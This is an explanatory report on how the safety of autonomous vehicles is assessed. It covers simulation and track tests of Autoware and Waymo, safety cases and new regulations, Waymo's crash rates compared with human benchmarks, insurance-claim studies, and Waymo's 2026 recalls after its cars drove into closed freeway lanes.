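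*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports simulation tests of Autoware.Universe, the latest version of the open-source Autoware system. The system passed the tests for 6 of the 14 skills. It had no collisions at traffic lights, at pedestrian crossings or when other cars cut in. But it collided in 79% of cases where a pedestrian crossed away from a crossing, and in 71% of those where an oncoming vehicle strayed into its lane. It also drove oddly in some of the tests it passed. For example, it overreacted to 81% of cut-ins, and braking harder than necessary can cause the car behind to run into it.

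For the second part, Autoware drove about 3,500 laps of a simulated copy of the Mcity test facility in Michigan, in traffic that used the importance-sampling approach of Feng, Sun and colleagues. Its estimated crash rate was one per 330 miles, compared with one per 330,000 miles for human drivers.

Human traffic in the same simulator had a crash rate 2% below the real one. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers had adjusted how often simulated drivers make mistakes to match real crash statistics. Still, an error in the traffic model would have to be enormous to account for a thousandfold difference.

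The laps also exposed faults that the list of skills had missed. When another car strayed slightly while entering a small roundabout, Autoware planned a new path and then got stuck, but only if the two cars were in particular positions relative to each other. The developers fixed the fault after the researchers reported it. In another case, Autoware stopped at a green light because its prediction software, which took no account of traffic lights, predicted that a crossing car would drive through a red light.

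The researchers gave Autoware the exact positions of other road users, so neither part tested its perception. They also limited the test to daylight, good weather and roads with speed limits up to 30 mph. The 14 skills cover types of collision that make up 63% of reported crashes in the surrounding county, but none of them involves roadworks.

The only commercial system in the study was a Tesla Model 3 running version 12.5.5 of Full Self-Driving, released in 2024. On the track, at about 20 mph, the car had to avoid a dummy car and a dummy child mounted on robotic platforms. It used its own sensors and passed all ten cases, which covered two skills. Ten passes are too few to rule out a failure rate of 25%. Liu and colleagues present the trial as a demonstration that outsiders can test a commercial car this way.

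### Replaying fatal crashes

In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, Waymo researchers Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) took their test cases from fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, where the company's cars now drive. They started with all 107 fatal crashes from 2008 to 2017 and kept 72, excluding, for example, those on roads with speed limits above 45 mph and those where the road had since changed too much. An engineering firm reconstructed the crashes from police reports, photographs and other records, without knowing that Waymo would use the reconstructions to test its software.

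The researchers then replaced one driver at a time with a simulated Waymo car. They called the driver who made the first unexpected move the initiator, and the one who had to react the responder. For example, a driver who runs a stop sign and hits a car on the main road is the initiator, and the driver of that car is the responder.

Replacing the original driver with Waymo's system could have prevented a crash through timing alone. If the original driver was speeding, a car that kept to the limit would reach the junction later, after the other vehicle had gone. The researchers therefore adjusted the Waymo car's starting point so that the two vehicles would still collide if neither reacted. They also made the test harder by assuming that the other driver did nothing to avoid the crash.

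In the initiator role, the Waymo car avoided the collision in all 52 simulations. In the responder role, it avoided 32 of 39 collisions (82%) and made another four less severe. The remaining three, in which another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind, were unchanged. Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021) adds that 20 of the simulations involved a pedestrian or cyclist, and that the car avoided the crash or made it less severe in all 20.

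The 100% result mainly shows that the software doesn't make the mistakes that led human drivers into these crashes. Much of that comes from obeying speed limits and traffic lights and staying in control of the car. This is a real benefit because such mistakes kill people, but the result is little evidence of how well the car handles difficult situations.

The 82% figure is a better measure of skill, but the original drivers are a poor benchmark. They were all in fatal crashes, because the records leave out drivers who escaped similar situations. If attentive drivers avoid 99 out of 100 such collisions, the records include only the one they didn't avoid.

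Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, later used a stricter benchmark, a model of a sober driver who is always watching the danger. They note that no human driver is this consistent. In 16 conflicts reconstructed from fatal crashes in Chandler, the Waymo car prevented 12 collisions and the model prevented 10. The car reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, compared with 84% for the model. This suggests that Waymo's software responds at least as well as an attentive person, but a difference of two collisions could easily be due to chance.

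Both studies leave out crashes that people almost never have. A sober, attentive driver rarely drives down a lane closed by cones, so replaying human crashes would not reveal a learned policy that did so every night. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may not represent the crashes an automated fleet would have. It includes only crashes on dry roads, and they simulated only one version of each, although police records often leave speeds and timing uncertain.

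Waymo considers such crashes for inclusion in a library of thousands of conflicts, which also draws on recordings of ordinary driving and Waymo's own road tests. The company also creates conflicts entirely in simulation because it can't repeat a large number of track tests for every software release, according to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022).

### Combining the results in a safety case

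A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. Other industries adopted safety cases long before carmakers did, often after disasters. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, lists topics a safety case should address but lets the developer choose the form of the case.

ISO 34502 offers guidance on one kind of evidence, scenario-based tests. BSI's *Road vehicles. Test scenarios for automated driving systems* gives the standard's scope as limited-access highways, so a robotaxi developer who wants to use the standard's method for roadworks on city streets has to justify extending it.

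Waymo has published the twelve criteria it uses to approve a software release. In *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025) explain that some concern the engineering process, such as whether analysts have examined every hazard in scope. For the criteria that concern driving, Waymo compares predicted collision rates with those of human drivers, and the car's reactions in conflicts with those of a reference driver such as the attentive model. It also assesses compliance with traffic rules, behaviour near pedestrians and cyclists, and unnecessary stops.

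This mixture addresses the two main promises a developer might make: a low average rate of harm and competence in each kind of situation. Favarò and colleagues think it is a mistake to choose between them. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) similarly distinguishes "global" from "scenario-based" criteria, and calls for developers to argue separately about the risk from unknown scenarios.

### One claim about roadworks

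An earlier paper, *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023), gives the template that Waymo uses for its arguments. Each claim needs one argument that the criterion is reasonable and another that credible evidence shows the car meets it. Beside each argument, Favarò and colleagues list the evidence, its limitations, and the alternatives they rejected. Waymo has published the method but not the completed case, so the numbers in this example are invented.

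Suppose the developer wants to claim that its car behaves safely at lane closures. The main **hazard** is that the car enters the closed lane and hits a worker. This could happen because the perception system misses the cones, because the planner treats a gap between two cones as a way through, or because a remote assistant gives the car bad advice. Engineers write a requirement for each cause, such as detecting the first cone from at least 100 metres away, and test each requirement separately.

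The developer then sets an **acceptance criterion** that the car may enter the closed lane in fewer than one in 10,000 encounters. To show that this is reasonable, the developer estimates that a car meets a lane closure every 100 miles, or 10,000 times in a million miles. A car right at the limit would enter one closed lane per million miles. If one entry in fifty injures somebody, that adds 0.02 injuries per million miles, less than 3% of the human rate of 0.77.

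Under the rule of three, the **evidence** would need to include about 30,000 encounters in which the car does not enter the closure. Simulation could supply most of them. Staged closures on a test track would help show whether the simulated car detects closures and brakes like the real one. Road tests with a safety driver would show whether the simulated closures resemble those that road crews set up.

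The evidence is only as good as the resemblance between the test closures and those the car will meet on the road. For example, a policy might always fail at cones just past the crest of a hill at night, which a car meets ten times in a million miles. These make up one closure in 1,000, so a random sample of 30,000 closures would include about 30 of them, and the policy would clearly miss the target. But if the developer built all 30,000 from daytime recordings, the policy could pass every one. If the developer then stated under limitations that the tests included no closures at night, a reviewer could ask for them.

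A car could also meet the criterion by stopping in front of every closure and waiting for help, so the developer needs a second criterion that limits such stops. One of Waymo's criteria covers improper stops and stranded cars, especially near fast traffic.

Outsiders can't check how demanding Waymo's criteria are because the company doesn't publish its numerical targets. Favarò and colleagues say industry and regulators must first agree on which measures to use. They also say nobody can yet combine all the risks into one figure, so senior staff weigh the twelve results together. A single failed measure rarely settles the decision, although a single event has blocked a release. The published criteria would therefore not automatically stop a release that did badly in one class of situation.

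The safety researcher Nancy Leveson has criticised safety cases for encouraging confirmation bias, since people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Waymo's columns for limitations and rejected alternatives are a response to this. Safety specialists who didn't develop or run the tests do the writing, and another internal reviewer checks it. These are sensible precautions, but all of these people work for the company that wants to launch the car. Favarò and colleagues themselves warn that a well-made argument doesn't imply a good driving system.

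### What regulators require about coverage

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). One text, UN Regulation 185, is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. The other, Global Technical Regulation 26, also suits countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, such as the United States and Canada. Regulation 185 was not yet in force at the start of December 2026, because the underlying treaty gives countries at least six months to object.

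Both texts rely on a safety case. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), written before the vote, explains that an approval authority or designated assessor reviews the safety case and audits how well the manufacturer's scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions. According to a UN session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, a Japanese official explained that the drafts depended less on strict pass-or-fail tests than on the safety case, the company's safety management and monitoring after launch.

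The manufacturer must explain how its scenarios give "reasonable coverage of the ODD [operational design domain] and its boundaries". *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, published by Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, interprets this as requiring defined coverage measures and targets. But the quoted wording sets no figure, so the nine lane-closure tests could count as 100% coverage or as 11%.

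With no fixed figure, much depends on whether the assessor can consider scenarios beyond the manufacturer's list. SAE's *ADS* (2026), an April proposal from the engineering society, would have let assessors identify missing scenarios and request evidence on them. The European Commission's *ADS* (2026), a proposal from the same month, described how an assessor might choose scenarios for confirmatory tests based on the system's design and the claims in its safety case. Such tests are the best protection against a policy tuned to pass its approval tests. But if the assessor relies only on the manufacturer's description of the system, a hazard missing from that description may also be missing from the tests.

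Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a self-driving car to be able to drive safely and legally without human supervision. Ministers must write safety principles that aim for a standard at least as high as that of careful and competent human drivers. This standard is tougher than the average for all drivers, which includes crashes by people who were drunk or asleep, and closer to Waymo's model of an attentive driver. The Act sets no minimum number of miles or scenarios. In June 2025, the government said it planned to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027, with small pilot services starting earlier.

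American federal law has traditionally let manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet equipment standards, and NHTSA intervenes mainly through investigations and recalls once the cars are on the road. A paper that NHTSA (2026) submitted to a UN meeting in October lists "potential chapters" on safety cases, roadworks, driving skills and methods of testing, but specifies no required level of coverage for any of them.

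California sets a minimum number of test miles in new rules that its Department of Motor Vehicles announced on 28 April 2026. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a requirement of 50,000 miles of driverless testing before commercial deployment, on top of miles with a test driver. The total is at least 100,000 miles for an ordinary car, according to Inside Global Tech, and a million for a heavy truck. The company must also describe its safety case, which the department may discuss with outside experts.

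The mileage requirement can catch a very bad system but can't show that a car is as safe as a human driver. At the rate measured in the Michigan simulation, Autoware would crash about 300 times in 100,000 miles. But a car that crashes five times as often as human drivers has a 39% chance of covering that distance without a reported crash. Even if a car did so, the result would show with 95% confidence only that its crash rate is less than 16 times the human rate.

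The number of miles also doesn't show which situations the car met, so the description of the safety case has to cover them. As robotaxi companies expand, certain changes, such as operating on different days, require a modified permit and more evidence. The state's utilities commission has its own rules for passenger services, and in *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), Waymo asked it to approve an updated passenger safety plan for an expanded operational design domain.

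### Releasing a car in stages

Since no test before launch can establish a low death rate, developers gather some of the evidence by releasing the car gradually. Favarò and colleagues describe four ways Waymo can limit exposure: exclude difficult conditions such as dense fog, install new software on a few cars first, cap the fleet's total mileage, and allow fewer miles in cities where it is less certain of the car's performance.

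Suppose an update causes ten extra injuries per million miles, and the developer notices the fault after one injury but needs five days to trace it and withdraw the software. The expected number of extra injuries is roughly

1 + r × m × d

where r is the extra injury rate per mile, m is the number of miles driven per day, and d is the delay in days. If the whole fleet has the update and drives 4 million miles a week, the total is about 30. If only 1% of the fleet has it, the total is about 1.3.

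A slower release therefore prevents most of the harm that occurs during the delay, but not the first injury. To prevent that injury too, the developer has to notice warning signs such as hard braking or near misses, which are much more common than injuries. If near misses rose from 100 to 1,000 per million miles, 1% of the fleet would record about 40 in a week instead of four.

A staged release works badly for rare situations because its cautious start gives little evidence about them. In a week, the same small group of cars would drive 40,000 miles and have a 67% chance of meeting no cones past the crest of a hill at night. The developer might then extend the update to the whole fleet, which would meet about 40 such closures in the following week. Developers therefore also need to test those situations in simulation or by setting them up deliberately.

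### Early deployment and public risk

The case for early deployment begins with the harm human drivers already do. Scanlon and colleagues put American road deaths at nearly 36,000 a year. If automated cars were 20% safer and did a tenth of the driving, each year of delay would mean roughly 700 avoidable deaths. Requiring companies to prove safety through test mileage before launch would delay deployment indefinitely, because a company can't drive 11 billion test miles without a fleet much like a commercial one.

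Early deployment can be reasonable even if the developer isn't sure the car is safe. Suppose that, after testing, there is an 80% chance that the car injures people half as often as human drivers do, and a 20% chance that it injures them three times as often. A million-mile trial would then cause, on average, as many injuries as human drivers would over the same distance (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 3 = 1).

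The trial would also provide evidence of how safe the car is. The safer car has a 68% chance of completing it without an injury, and the more dangerous car has a 10% chance. A trial without an injury therefore raises the probability that the car is the safer one from 80% to 96%. The developer can expand the service if the results are good, or stop if they are bad.

The 80% estimate is the weak point. If the true figure is 50%, the car is on average 75% more dangerous than human drivers during the trial. The developer supplies most of the evidence for the estimate and profits from a launch, so the public has good reason to want someone else to check it.

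Even if the estimate were right, Koopman and Widen would still have concerns, including negligence, fairness, and the transfer of risk from one group to another. Unlike passengers, pedestrians and road workers have no say in whether a robotaxi drives past them. In 2023, a Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet. Liu and colleagues count this among the events that eroded public trust.

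Society accepts that new human drivers also impose a risk on people who never agreed to it. But a bad learner drives only one car, while a fault in a driving policy is present in every car that runs it. A mileage cap limits how many people that fault can hurt, but doesn't change who they are. If the fault concerns traffic cones, the people hurt are likely to be road workers, while most of the people spared by fewer drunk-driving crashes are not road workers.

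## What the crash records of driverless fleets show

Operating robotaxi services give the most direct evidence of average harm, because their cars drive in real traffic with nobody at the wheel. Waymo is the only operator in the United States that publishes enough mileage data for outsiders to calculate a reliable crash rate. By the end of June 2026, it had recorded 271.3 million rider-only miles (miles on public roads with no human driver in the vehicle) in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

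The company compares its crashes over that distance with the number it would expect from human drivers in the same areas:

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Pedestrian crash with injury | 93 | 7 | −93% |
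| Cyclist crash with injury | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcycle crash with injury | 43 | 8 | −82% |

The categories overlap. The counts in the first three rows are calculated from the rates and differences that Waymo publishes. They include crashes that other people caused but exclude those in which nothing touched the Waymo car, because police records on human drivers exclude them too.

### How Waymo calculates the human benchmark

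For the counties where it operates, Waymo starts with state records of crashes reported to police and official estimates of how far people drive. It keeps only the data on passenger vehicles and excludes freeways.

It then counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had a crash after 100 miles. The second figure is the right one to compare with a fleet's crash rate, which includes every crash its cars are in. The average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so counting crashes would make human drivers look nearly twice as safe as they are.

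The next step adjusts for location, because robotaxis do more of their driving in busy districts than most people do. Waymo divides each city into small areas and calculates

benchmark = Σ wᵢ × (crashed vehicles in area i / miles people drive in area i)

where wᵢ is the share of Waymo's own miles in area i. In an invented city, people crash six times per million miles in the centre and twice in the suburbs. If they do a quarter of their driving in the centre, their average is three. A robotaxi fleet that does three-quarters of its driving there gets a benchmark of five.

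The last step corrects for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes never reach the police, so Waymo divides the human injury rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. Without this correction, the expected number of injury crashes would fall from 1,024 to about 696, and Waymo's reduction would fall from 82% to 74%. The benchmarks for serious injuries and airbags have no such correction, which if anything favours the human drivers.

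Waymo takes its own crash data from the reports that companies must file under a federal order. For serious injuries, it also requests the police report and counts the crash only if police recorded a death or an incapacitating injury, as they would for human drivers. In June 2025, NHTSA stopped requiring reports of some minor crashes. Waymo (2025) therefore dropped its comparison of crashes with any property damage, but says the new reporting rule doesn't affect the injury and airbag figures.

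### A second count by the insurers' institute

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger repeated the comparison in *Rise of the machines* (2026) for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. They used Waymo's mileage figures but chose which crashes to count themselves.

Researchers started with the federal crash reports that robotaxi companies filed from July 2021 to December 2024. After removing duplicates, crashes on private property and crashes during manual driving, they had 736 left. They read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no prominent name on its side. The answer was yes or maybe for 159 crashes, or 22%.

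Driverless Waymo cars were in 64 of these crashes over about 50 million miles. Their rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles was 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06 (95% confidence interval: 60% to 75%).

The result depends on the researchers' judgement, but the crash reports allow a rough check because many mention police involvement. They mention it for 68% of the crashes marked yes, 42% of those marked maybe, and 16% of those marked no. That is about 180 crashes in total, compared with the 159 the researchers counted. Increasing Waymo's count by the same proportion would lower the reduction only from 68% to about 64%.

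Austin drew attention as the exception, for example in Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin*. Waymo's crash rate there was 3% above the human rate, but that rate was based on two crashes in 555,000 miles. With so few crashes, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.4 to 13 per million miles. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin, and its injury crash rate was 84% below its benchmark.

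In San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues found a reduction of only 35%, while Waymo's own figures show 90% fewer injury crashes, one of the company's best results for any city. The two studies count different crashes, but they disagree about injuries mainly because they use different human benchmarks. This table gives injury crashes per million miles. The last column divides the police-reported rates from Teoh and colleagues by 0.68 to allow for unreported crashes.

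| City | Waymo cars, to June 2026 | Waymo's human benchmark | Human rate based on Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 2.0 |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 2.6 |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 2.1 |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 1.9 |

Waymo's benchmark and the one used by Teoh and colleagues nearly match in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but Waymo's is about three and a half times as high in San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban region, including Oakland, although Waymo's driverless cars stayed mostly within San Francisco during the study period. Waymo's benchmark is also weighted toward the districts where its cars drive most. It is probably the fairer comparison, since dense streets have more crashes per mile.

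Still, San Francisco accounts for more than half of the injury crashes that Waymo expects from human drivers across all five areas. Using the lower human benchmark there would reduce the overall improvement from 82% to about 71%.

### How much three serious crashes can show

Three is a small number, and Waymo may have been lucky. To find out how lucky, let m be the number of serious crashes the fleet would have on average over this distance. If crashes are independent, the chance of having three or fewer is

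e⁻ᵐ (1 + m + m²/2 + m³/6)

This falls to 2.5% when m is about 8.8, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval. Since 8.8 is about 15% of the expected 58, the fleet has at least 85% fewer serious crashes than human drivers if the benchmark is right. If the San Francisco benchmark is too high by the same factor as for injuries, the expected number falls to about 34 and the minimum reduction to roughly three-quarters. The benchmark would have to be more than six times too high for that minimum reduction to vanish.

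The count of three may also be incomplete. Waymo's city rates imply only one serious crash around Phoenix, but two crashes there may qualify. A motorcyclist died after hitting a Waymo car in Tempe in September 2025. In June 2026, a speeding SUV ran into a stopped Waymo car in nearby Scottsdale, and the SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries, according to a federal report reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. At least one of these crashes is missing from the count, perhaps because the police report rated the injury as less severe or wasn't available, since Waymo marks a crash as "unknown" until it gets the report. Adding one crash would change the reduction from 95% to 93%.

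Other possible additions happened after June. In Los Angeles, a car hit a pedestrian in July and then crossed the centre line into a Waymo car, according to The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard*. The Machine Record also lists an SUV driving on the wrong side of the road that drove at a Waymo car in Los Angeles in September. Speeding cars hit Waymo cars in Atlanta in October and in Phoenix in November.

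If the police confirm a serious injury in all four crashes, Waymo will have had four serious crashes in about 80 million miles, compared with the about 17 that its benchmark predicts. That ratio would be worse than before June, but the comparison is uneven because the earlier count includes only confirmed injuries.

### Deaths

At the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. News reports describe at least two deaths over that period in crashes that involved a driverless Waymo car:

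- In San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding car slammed into a line of vehicles waiting at a traffic light, one of them an empty Waymo car. Shaban, a reporter for NBC Bay Area, said that the crash killed a passenger in another vehicle, and that nobody was blaming the Waymo car.
- In the Tempe crash, an empty Waymo car was turning right and giving way to a pedestrian when the motorcyclist ran into the back of it. Boing Boing (2025) relayed the company's account that another car hit him less than a second later and drove off.

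A third death followed in Dallas in August 2026. An SUV doing about 35 mph hit a man who was crossing the road and threw him about 30 feet into the path of an empty Waymo car. The car had detected the man from 150 feet away and slowed from 24 mph to about 5 mph before he struck its left rear side, according to *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026). Those figures come from Waymo and the police, who said nobody was at fault. Waymo says the car stopped immediately after the collision.

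Comparing two deaths with three isn't quite fair to Waymo, because the national rate counts each death once, while a fleet has to count any fatal crash its cars are in. The IIHS data give a closer comparison. Human drivers in the study areas were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion non-freeway miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would be in about six fatal crashes over the distance Waymo has driven.

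A fleet with the same risk as those drivers would have a 6% chance of being in two or fewer fatal crashes. If three fatal crashes were expected, the chance would be 42%. Both figures are above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, which fits Waymo's statement that it hasn't driven far enough to report fatal crashes separately. Another road user set off the crash in all three deaths. That adds some information, but three crashes show little about how often the policy itself might kill someone.

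### Which crashes the cars avoid

Waymo's advantage varies a great deal by type of crash. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, 96% fewer than the expected 404. They had two injury crashes that involved no other road user, compared with an expected 72. But they had 88 rear-end injury crashes, only 48% fewer than the expected 169, and these make up almost half of all Waymo's injury crashes.

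The IIHS data help explain the difference. In two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did and were hit from behind 40% less often. The 40% figure is based on 13 crashes, so the true reduction could be zero. A driving policy can do little about a distracted driver behind it, but it can avoid braking harder than necessary. The crash counts don't show how often unnecessarily hard braking contributed.

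Other people's mistakes also explain many of the crashes that driverless cars still have. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 driverless Waymo crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and found serious errors by other drivers in many of them. Teoh and colleagues judged that Waymo's car was, or may have been, the main contributor in 10 of the 64 driverless Waymo crashes they studied. Even a perfect policy would therefore be in some crashes as long as it shared the road with people.

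Empty cars also lower the number of injuries. A human-driven car always has somebody in it, but 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS study were empty. Of the crashes with empty cars, 81% caused only property damage, compared with 55% of the others. If the crashes with empty cars had hurt people as often as the rest, Waymo's reduction in crashes with a known or possible injury would have been about 66% instead of 75%.

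Waymo replies that an empty car can still injure people outside it, and that its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside. Airbags went off in its own cars 95% less often than in the benchmark, so empty seats can't explain most of the improvement.

### What insurance claims add

Crash counts don't distinguish a driver who runs a red light from the driver they hit. Liability claims measure responsibility better, because insurers pay them when their customer is liable for someone else's loss.

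Swiss Re, a company that insures insurers, has worked with Waymo on two studies of insurance claims. In the first, which covered 3.8 million miles, Waymo had 76% fewer property damage claims than human drivers and no bodily injury claims. By the rule of three, having no injury claims over that distance shows only, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 0.8 per million miles.

The second study covered 25 million miles and found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. Some of Waymo's advantage over the average driver might come from the vehicle instead of the policy, because recent cars have better safety equipment. The study also compared Waymo with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, and the reductions were only slightly smaller, at 86% and 90%.

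These results support the view that Waymo's cars are rarely responsible for crashes. But Waymo took part in both studies, and the larger one covers less than a tenth of the distance its fleet has now driven. *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that NAMIC, an association of insurers, still wants credible data on the frequency, severity, causes and repair costs of claims before its members charge different rates for automated miles.

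### Conditions and software that the average combines

The comparison covers only surface streets, because Waymo has driven too few driverless freeway miles to report a separate result. The five areas it covers also get hardly any snow. The record therefore gives little support for predictions about how the cars would handle a Minneapolis winter or a lane closure at 65 mph.

Crash records don't show whether Waymo's cars or human drivers have the higher crash rate in the dark. As Teoh and colleagues point out, that comparison requires knowing how many miles each group drove in the dark. Nobody has those figures. About 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% for human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) presented this as a surprise because lidar doesn't need daylight, but a ride-hailing fleet may drive more at night.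 Waymo's benchmark doesn't resolve this, because it adjusts for place but not for time of day.

The total also combines many versions of the software. Waymo (2026) had reported just over 220 million miles to the end of March, so nearly a fifth of the record comes from the next three months. Waymo argues that splitting the record by version would leave too few crashes to analyse, and that its safety case, not the crash record, justifies each new release.

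A bad version could therefore go unnoticed in the total. Suppose a version with five times the usual rate of serious crashes drives 40 million miles before the next update. It would cause about two extra serious crashes, and the overall reduction would slip from 95% to 91%. A fault in one rare type of situation can be even harder to see. A fault that adds 0.02 injury crashes per million miles would cause about five extra crashes in the whole record, on top of 183.

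The crash record also reflects the work of remote staff, who help the cars with confusing scenes. They can also help after a crash. When a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica in January 2026, causing minor injuries, a remote agent in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB, which investigates transport accidents in the United States. Measuring the whole service makes sense because passengers benefit from all of it, but the crash rate can't show how the driving policy would do with slower or fewer remote staff.

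### What other operators' records show

None of this evidence carries over automatically to other companies, whose cars run different policies. For most of those companies, outsiders can't even calculate a crash rate, because federal rules require American operators to report crashes but not miles driven.

Teoh and colleagues counted ten Zoox crashes that a person might have reported to the police, none of them in driverless operation. The count is hard to judge without the mileage, since ten crashes would be a good record over 50 million miles but a terrible one over 500,000. Zoox has published how it estimates its risk before a release, but this method gives a forecast rather than a measured crash rate.

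Cruise had 41 such crashes in driverless operation, nearly all of them in 2023, the year it took its cars off the road. The researchers judged that its car was or may have been the main contributor in 22% of them, compared with 16% for Waymo. With so few crashes, that difference could easily be due to chance, and without mileage the data can't show which fleet had the higher crash rate.

Tesla had driven far fewer driverless miles. 凤凰网's *IIHS权威认证！Waymo自动驾驶事故率比人类低68%* (2026), a Chinese news report that drew on the American site Electrek, put the total at 380,000 in late July 2026. Over that distance, human drivers in the IIHS study would have about 1.5 police-reported crashes on average, and a 21% chance of having none. Even if Tesla's cars had no crashes, that would therefore be weak evidence about whether they are safer than human drivers. It would be no useful evidence about serious injuries,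 since Waymo's benchmark predicts only 0.08 serious crashes over the same distance.

Chinese companies such as Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide do most of their driving outside the United States, where the federal reporting order doesn't apply. Comparing them with Waymo would require their driverless miles, a complete list of their crashes, and a benchmark for human drivers on the same Chinese streets, because traffic and crash reporting differ between China and the United States.

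### Why supervised miles measure something else

Tesla owners use Full Self-Driving while watching the road, and other developers test with a safety driver at the wheel. These supervised miles can build up much faster than driverless ones, but their crash rate depends on both the policy and the human supervising it.

Suppose one policy would crash 100 times per million miles without supervision, and attentive supervisors prevent 99% of those crashes. A second policy would crash only twice per million miles, but its supervisors have grown bored and prevent half of its crashes. Both fleets record one crash per million miles, well below the human rate of about four in the IIHS study. Without supervisors, the first fleet would crash 25 times as often as human drivers, and the second would crash half as often as they do.

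The supervised record can't distinguish these two policies. The crash rate under supervision can also rise as a policy improves, if the people supervising it respond by paying less attention. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) warns that supervising a partly automated car is monotonous and tiring, and that many drivers trust such systems too much.

The IIHS data provide weak evidence that supervisors prevent some crashes by braking when the car is about to hit something. The automated car ran into something or someone in 11 of the 64 driverless Waymo crashes, but in only 1 of 41 crashes with a human driver on board. It did so in 3 of another 12 crashes, where the car had both a driver on board and remote staff. The evidence is weak because the numbers are small and the fleets differ.

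Customers' miles are also skewed because the driver chooses when to use the system. Someone who switches it on for a quiet main road and takes over at the roadworks gives it mostly easy miles. A driverless car has to deal with the roadworks too, or at least stop safely before them.

Developers can recover some of the missing information by recording every takeover and simulating what would have happened without it. If 20 of 1,000 takeovers prevented a crash in simulation, those 20 should count as crashes when estimating the policy's own crash rate. But the estimate then depends on how the simulator models other road users, and it leaves out any situation the driver avoided by taking over early.

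## What recalls reveal about untested situations

A fleet can have few crashes per mile while its cars keep mishandling one kind of situation. Recall filings are among the few public records that show this. When an American manufacturer decides that its vehicles have a safety defect, it must send NHTSA a report on the defect, the events behind the decision and the remedy. A robotaxi company owns its cars, so it can usually carry out a recall without a garage visit, by sending the cars new software or stopping them from driving in certain places or weather.

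Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counted the June 2026 recall as Waymo's sixth, and the company filed two more in November. The first, in February 2024, came after two of its cars hit the same towed pickup truck within minutes of each other. The next two concerned collisions with a utility pole and with gates and chains. The later recalls are more useful as case reports because they describe situations in which the cars did the wrong thing, mostly without hitting anything.

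### Closed freeway lanes

On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into freeway roadworks. Five more cars did the same on 19 April. Waymo told NHTSA that these were planned closures that the cars had failed to recognise. It restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes, including better information about closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into active roadworks. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, and on 8 June it decided to recall all 3,871 cars that could use freeways without a driver (recall 26E035).

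Waymo began installing the new software on 16 June. It was meant to recognise roadworks better, give them more priority over other hazards, and slow the car whenever it might be inside a work zone. Waymo also changed how it identified planned closures and let remote staff do more for a car that had entered one. Its cars began returning to freeways on 25 June.

The failure recurred in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recorded eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, when three cars entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another car tried to overtake police who were holding back traffic and briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it.

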